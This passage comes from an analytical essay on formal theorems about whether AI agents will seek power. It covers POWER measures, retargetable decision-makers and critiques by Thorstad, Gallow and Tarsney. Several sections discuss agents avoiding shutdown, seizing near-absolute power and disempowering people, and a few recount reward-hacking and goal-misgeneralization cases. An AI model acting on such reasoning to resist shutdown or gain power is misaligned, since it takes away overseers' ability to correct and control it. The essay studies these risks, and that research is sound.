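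Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about what people want, so the equal weights express a decision about which abilities to protect, not a forecast. The researchers also describe a version in which the robot gradually learns about people's goals. That version replaces the plain sum with an expected value under an explicit, changing distribution over goals. Depending on how quickly it learns, the robot would behave more like a protector of people's options or more like an assistant pursuing their current aims.

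### Judging by the worst case

A researcher who doesn't want to weight goals at all could score each situation by the goal it serves worst. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that this form is extremely general. Whenever a ranking of menus satisfies Monotonicity, any utility function that represents it can be written as

V(x) = min over tastes of (max over options on x).

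Gorno and Natenzon read the formula as describing someone who is uncertain about their future tastes and extremely pessimistic about which ones they will have.

With finitely many options, we can construct a suitable taste for each menu y. Under this taste, every option on y is worth V(y), and every other option is worth as much as the menu of all options. If x lies inside y, the best option on x is worth V(y). Otherwise x contains an option outside y and gets the highest possible score. The lowest score of x across these tastes is therefore the lowest V(y) among the menus that contain x. By Monotonicity this is V(x), since no menu that contains x is worse than x.

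The formula covers rankings that no average over tastes can reproduce. The host who valued a menu only if it had steak, chicken and tofu violated Kreps's second axiom, but the host's ranking is a worst case over three tastes, one for each dish. Suppes describes a libertarian with the same kind of ranking, who considers people free only if they have every civil liberty.

Because the formula fits every monotonic ranking, writing a measure as a worst case shows only that the measure satisfies Monotonicity. Counting, for example, is an average over goals that each value only one option. It is also a worst case over a quite different list of tastes, in each of which the options on some menu y are each worth the length of y and all other options are worth n. For menus of lotteries, the tastes in the construction also don't have to follow expected utility, so they may not correspond to reward functions.

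Suppose the only goals the researcher allows are reward functions, including every one with rewards between 0 and 1. One of these functions gives 0 to every state, so under it the best choice from any menu is worth 0. The worst case is therefore 0 in every situation, and all situations tie.

Leaving out that function changes little, because other reward functions give every state nearly 0. A stricter rule would include only reward functions whose best state is worth 1 and whose worst is worth 0. The worst case is then always a function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, since any other function with the same best state gives at least as much reward everywhere. A situation's score is therefore the agent's highest chance of reaching the state that is hardest to reach from there. Shutdown, L1 and R1 still score 0, because some states are out of reach from each of them.

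For Tarsney's branches with three outcomes, the same rule ranks "boost" above "exclude". If the researcher instead includes only goals of avoiding a single outcome, the order reverses.

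## Judging what follows for claims that AI agents seek power

Power measures score situations, not what agents do. Whether those scores support the claim that AI agents will seek power depends first on whose uncertainty the goal distribution D describes.

### Three readings of the goal distribution

Suppose an agent can go left to place A, or right to a room from which it can choose place B or place C. The agent is rewarded only for where it ends up, and the rewards for the three places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best available choice is then 1/2 if it goes left and 2/3 if it goes right.

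On one reading, D describes the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal. The agent knows its goal and goes right unless A is its favorite, so the observer should expect it to go right with probability 2/3. Turner and colleagues use D this way when it represents "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". Developers may deploy a system without knowing its exact reward function, and anyone reasoning about future systems knows even less.

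On another reading, D describes an agent that doesn't yet know its own goal and will learn it after it moves. This agent compares 1/2 with 2/3 and always goes right. Kreps's diner is in the same position, as is an AI assistant that hasn't yet learned what its user wants.

D can also describe what an evaluator cares about. An architect might want a building to suit many possible users, and Heitzig and Potham's robot protects people's ability to reach whatever goals they have. For such an evaluator, the room on the right is better than place A, but we can't predict from this where anyone will go.

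The first two readings come further apart if going right is risky. Suppose that with some probability the agent never reaches the room and gets a reward of 0:

| Risk on the right | Agents that will learn their goal later | Agents that already know their goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | All go right | 67% go right |
| 10% | All go right | 60% go right |
| 40% | None go right | 40% go right |

An agent that will learn its goal later accepts any risk below 25%, because 3/4 of 2/3 is 1/2. Among agents that already know their goals, some want B so much more than A that they accept a large risk, and others would go left even if the right were safe.

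An agent that knows its goal therefore gains nothing from keeping options that would only serve other goals. If its favorite place is C, it loses nothing when B closes. It may still want several routes to C in case one is blocked, but the lotteries on its menu already include that uncertainty about the world. Tarsney explicitly assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change.

Mixing up the readings can make an argument that AI agents seek power look stronger than it is. An agent that doesn't know what it will want, like Kreps's diner, has a reason to keep its options open. Our own uncertainty about what an agent wants gives it no such reason. An observer can still work out how many of the possible goals would lead an agent to keep its options open, and how probable those goals are.

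### Having more POWER and being chosen less often

Even on the observer's reading, a higher score doesn't make an action more likely. Turner and colleagues prove this in Proposition B.1 with the earlier example, where the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 rather than 2/3) is optimal for only a third of goals.

The following layout produces these numbers. A lounge is north of the start, and the agent can stay there forever or walk on to a hall. The hall is northeast of the start. The agent can't stay in the hall, but from there it can enter either of two rooms and stay. Rewards are independent and uniform, and the discount rate is close to 1, so where the agent settles matters most.

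The agent can settle in any of three places from the lounge but only two from the hall, so the lounge has more POWER.

An agent at the start that knows its goal goes north if the lounge is its favorite of the three places. If one of the rooms is its favorite, it goes northeast, because going north through the lounge would use one step that it could have spent in the room. The lounge is the favorite for only a third of goals.

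POWER and the probability of being optimal give different results because only POWER includes how much reward is gained or lost under each goal. An agent that prefers a room loses only one step's difference in reward by going north, which is negligible over a long future, but an agent that prefers the lounge would lose the difference at every step by going northeast. The lounge is the favorite a third of the time, and its reward then exceeds that of the better room by 1/4 on average, which accounts for the gap of 1/12 between 3/4 and 2/3.

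Choosing a different D wouldn't remove the problem. The lounge gives access to every place the hall does, so with a discount rate close to 1 it has at least as much POWER under every goal distribution. Turner and colleagues also show that an action can tend to seek more POWER without tending to be optimal, so taking a vote over rearranged goals doesn't remove the problem either. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restates these results next to a figure captioned "Power-seeking is not necessarily convergently instrumental".

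The two measures agree at certain forks. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the places where an agent could settle in one part include a copy of those in the other. Turner and colleagues prove that for agents that maximize their long-run average reward, the action leading to the larger part tends both to give the agent more POWER and to be optimal. They expect such forks to be fairly common where actions are irreversible. The lounge and the hall are not such a fork, because both lead to the same two rooms.

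According to the theorem, agents tend not to settle in one particular place if they could settle in several others. For a robot, this means only that it probably won't stand in the center of a room forever, though it may well pass through. But an agent usually can't leave shutdown once it enters, so an agent that would rather settle elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

### Agents that are not optimal

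Real AI systems rarely find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) aims to show that the counting results don't require optimal agents.

Their first example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can be killed immediately by a ghost, or survive and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent's utilities for these three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in the other four. Swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's turns any utility function that favors death into one that favors survival.

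The argument needs only a procedure whose choices change when its settings change. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable from death to survival if there is a swap that turns every setting under which death is more likely into one under which survival is more likely. Maximizing utility is retargetable in this sense, and so is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that chooses death under every setting is not retargetable.

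The tendency is stronger if several different swaps work. Turner and Tadepalli prove that with n suitable swaps that never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many rearrangements favor the larger set of outcomes as favor the smaller one. They apply this to the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can start by climbing down a ladder or making one of four other moves. If a program learns by trial and error which first move earns the most reward, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards lead it to prefer one of the other four moves as lead it to prefer climbing down the ladder.

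In the same example, whether the program tends to survive depends on whether its rewards are attached to moves or to outcomes. Suppose climbing down is the only first move that doesn't kill the player. If the program is rewarded for its moves, most rearrangements of the rewards lead it to choose a different move and die. If it is rewarded for where it ends up, most lead it to survive, because a living player can reach more places. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference. To use their theorem to predict that an agent will try to survive, we must first show that its training would retarget it among distant consequences and not merely among moves.

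The theorem also still counts settings, so it doesn't show which settings developers will use. It applies to a trained AI system only if changing the reward function changes what the trained system pursues. Turner and Tadepalli consider this likely for advanced systems but call it speculation. They also note that a reward function may describe a trained agent's goals poorly, since rewards change an agent during training without necessarily becoming something it wants. Turner has since said that both papers mistakenly treat reward as what the agent is trying to get, the original paper on POWER strongly and the later paper less so. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about aligning AI systems.

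A distribution over reward functions could describe the rewards developers will specify or the goals agents will end up with. Predicting agents' behavior requires the distribution over goals. Evidence about the rewards developers will specify supports such predictions only with a theory of how training turns rewards into goals.

### What counting says about a particular agent

Thorstad argues that we learn very little about how any actual agent will behave by counting the ways its goals could be rearranged. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Thorstad still wouldn't commit one, because upbringing and moral learning made the actual values far more likely than the rearranged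 ones. Adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't change that.

Thorstad (2024) frames the objection as a question of perspective. Rearrangements are irrelevant from the agent's own perspective, because it acts on the goal it has. If it is unsure of its goal, D already includes that uncertainty. From an outside perspective, rearrangements matter only if designers or training environments could easily have been different enough to give the agent a rearranged goal. Whether they could have been is an engineering question that the theorems don't address.

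The best reply is that counting goals shows how accurate training must be, not how one well-trained agent will behave. If most ways of getting a goal wrong favor avoiding shutdown, developers can't expect errors to cancel out, and they need a method accurate enough to produce a goal that is an exception. This reply is sound, but it leaves open how accurate present methods are.

Thorstad's Dreamland example raises a different problem. It takes the environment with shutdown and two rooms and replaces shutdown with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything either room offers, so by the same theorem most rearrangements favor entering it. With 98 dream states and independent,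 uniform rewards, an agent that can settle in any dream state or in either of the two places on the right would choose Dreamland 98% of the time.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to retire them. If agents would see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike, then we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, as the argument about shutdown tried to do.

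A defender of the theorems should accept the second option and explain why the outside world is different. Training rewards agents for results in the outside world, such as working software or delivered parcels, so it gives them reason to care about differences there, but no comparable reason to care which sheep they count. This answer is reasonable, and it makes the prediction depend on what training leads agents to care about rather than on the number of states.

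### Evidence about the goals of trained systems

An as-if distribution from a representation theorem only summarizes a researcher's judgements about menus, so it is not evidence about the goals of trained systems. A symmetric D is a fair way to express having no information about an agent's goals, but that lack of information is not evidence about them either. Tarsney says the argument gives no reason to think real AI goals are random or close to it.

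Some direct evidence comes from two cases Thorstad describes, in which systems learned the wrong thing because developers rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. One agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was meant to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on end and let it fall.

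In two other cases the reward was fine but the agent generalized badly. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant. In other environments it cut them down as fast as it could, which destroyed the forest.

Each of these goals correlated with success during training, so none looks like a random rearrangement of the intended one. A realistic D for the chest-opening agent would be far from symmetric, because it would put nearly all its probability on goals involving chests and keys and almost none on, say, standing in a particular corner.

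This does not make avoiding shutdown less likely. An agent that has been shut down can collect neither keys nor the contents of chests, so shutdown scores lowest under both goals. With an even D, some share of agents would prefer shutdown to every other outcome, but here hardly any would. The argument that agents will avoid shutdown may therefore be stronger when we have evidence about training than when we have none, at least for agents whose goals are all about getting things done. The argument weakens again if developers also train an agent to accept being switched off and the training works, and neither conclusion requires counting rearrangements.

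Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophic ones, because the agents in these cases were very simple and systems trained on most of human knowledge understand far better what people mean. Thorstad tested this on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumors to run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

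That is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognize the mistake, but weak evidence about what an agent would do after long training to complete difficult tasks. Knowing that an action is wrong doesn't guarantee being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad's 2024 paper also draws this distinction, and places the burden of proof on those who expect the motivation to be missing. But for predicting behavior, both sides need evidence, because expecting moral understanding to carry over into action is also an assumption about D.

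### From more options to power over people

An agent can seek more options without harming anyone. Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems substitute a different premise for the one the argument for catastrophe needs. That argument must show that many agents would pursue goals that lead to humanity's disempowerment. The theorems instead support something closer to the claim that agents already pursuing such goals would resist being switched off. This matters for whether people could stop them, but it doesn't show where the goals would come from.

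Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers other agents, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow goes further, as Thorstad's 2024 paper reports. He finds that if one assumes little about how designers build an agent, the only convergent instrumental goals are keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people need not keep options open, because it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible, since an agent may prefer a branch where some option remains without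 going to great lengths to protect it.

In terms of menus, the question is which outcomes an agent distinguishes. If the agent cares about differences among futures with flourishing human partners, removing people takes many lotteries off its menu. If it cares only about the number of paperclips, removing people takes away nothing it would have used and may add a lottery with more paperclips. Given Gallow's point, the conclusion therefore does not follow for agents in general, but it still does for agents with narrow goals.

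Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't limit anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each has complete power over the order because each can get any pizza they choose. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power over the outcome does limit another's. So whether an AI agent gains options at people's expense depends on how those people would respond to it as well as on its goals, and a POWER score calculated for one agent alone doesn't include anyone else's loss.

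Gallow also warns that power can become useful by definition. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, the claim that agents would want it is uninformative. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative, because they show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to reach a larger menu. Proposition B.1 also helps answer Gallow's worry, because it gives a case in which most optimal agents choose the action with less POWER, which would be impossible if seeking POWER were merely another name for pursuing one's goals.

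### When nearly everything is within reach

Rankings that assume little about goals can't compare the options in most real choices, but Tarsney identifies an exception in absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Its menu contains every lottery, and therefore every other menu, so no agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer another position, whatever its goals. Expected utility changes gradually as a menu changes, so a position that offers almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

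An opportunity to seize such power would usually carry a risk of failure, which makes an agent's goals matter again. Say the worst outcome is worth 0 to an agent, the best is worth 1, and failure leads to the worst. An agent that expects 0.3 from doing nothing would then take a 40% chance of absolute power, but one that expects 0.95 would turn down a 90% chance. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or trying would require them to give up a lot. An agent that is easily satisfied and already doing well could be quite safe.

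In one case, even a claim about a risky attempt to gain power needs no assumption about the agent's goals. Suppose the attempt fails with probability 20%, and failure means shutdown. The attempt's menu then contains every lottery with at least a 20% chance of shutdown. If the agent already faces a 30% chance of shutdown whatever else it does, that menu includes everything it could otherwise achieve, so no goal defined over these outcomes gives it a reason to hold back. If its present risk is only 5%, some goals do. By this reasoning, agents that expect developers to replace them soon are more worrying than equally capable agents that don't.

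Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, in which many agents compete and even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there is dangerous and rules out other things worth having, such as a quiet private life. Convergence would then be little help in predicting what agents do. So the forecast depends on how far ahead of everyone else an AI system could get, which depends on capabilities and institutions and can't be worked out from a distribution over goals.

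All these results assume that agents care only about outcomes. An agent might instead be averse to seizing power, even when it would like the results. A reward function over states can represent this aversion only if the states record how the agent reached them, so that a future reached by seizing power counts as a different outcome from an otherwise identical future reached peacefully. Absolute power gained by force would then no longer offer every outcome, and the argument from containment would fail. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power for its own sake, so agents might still tend to seek power overall. But developers can try to train agents to have this aversion, so its probability depends on how well that training works.
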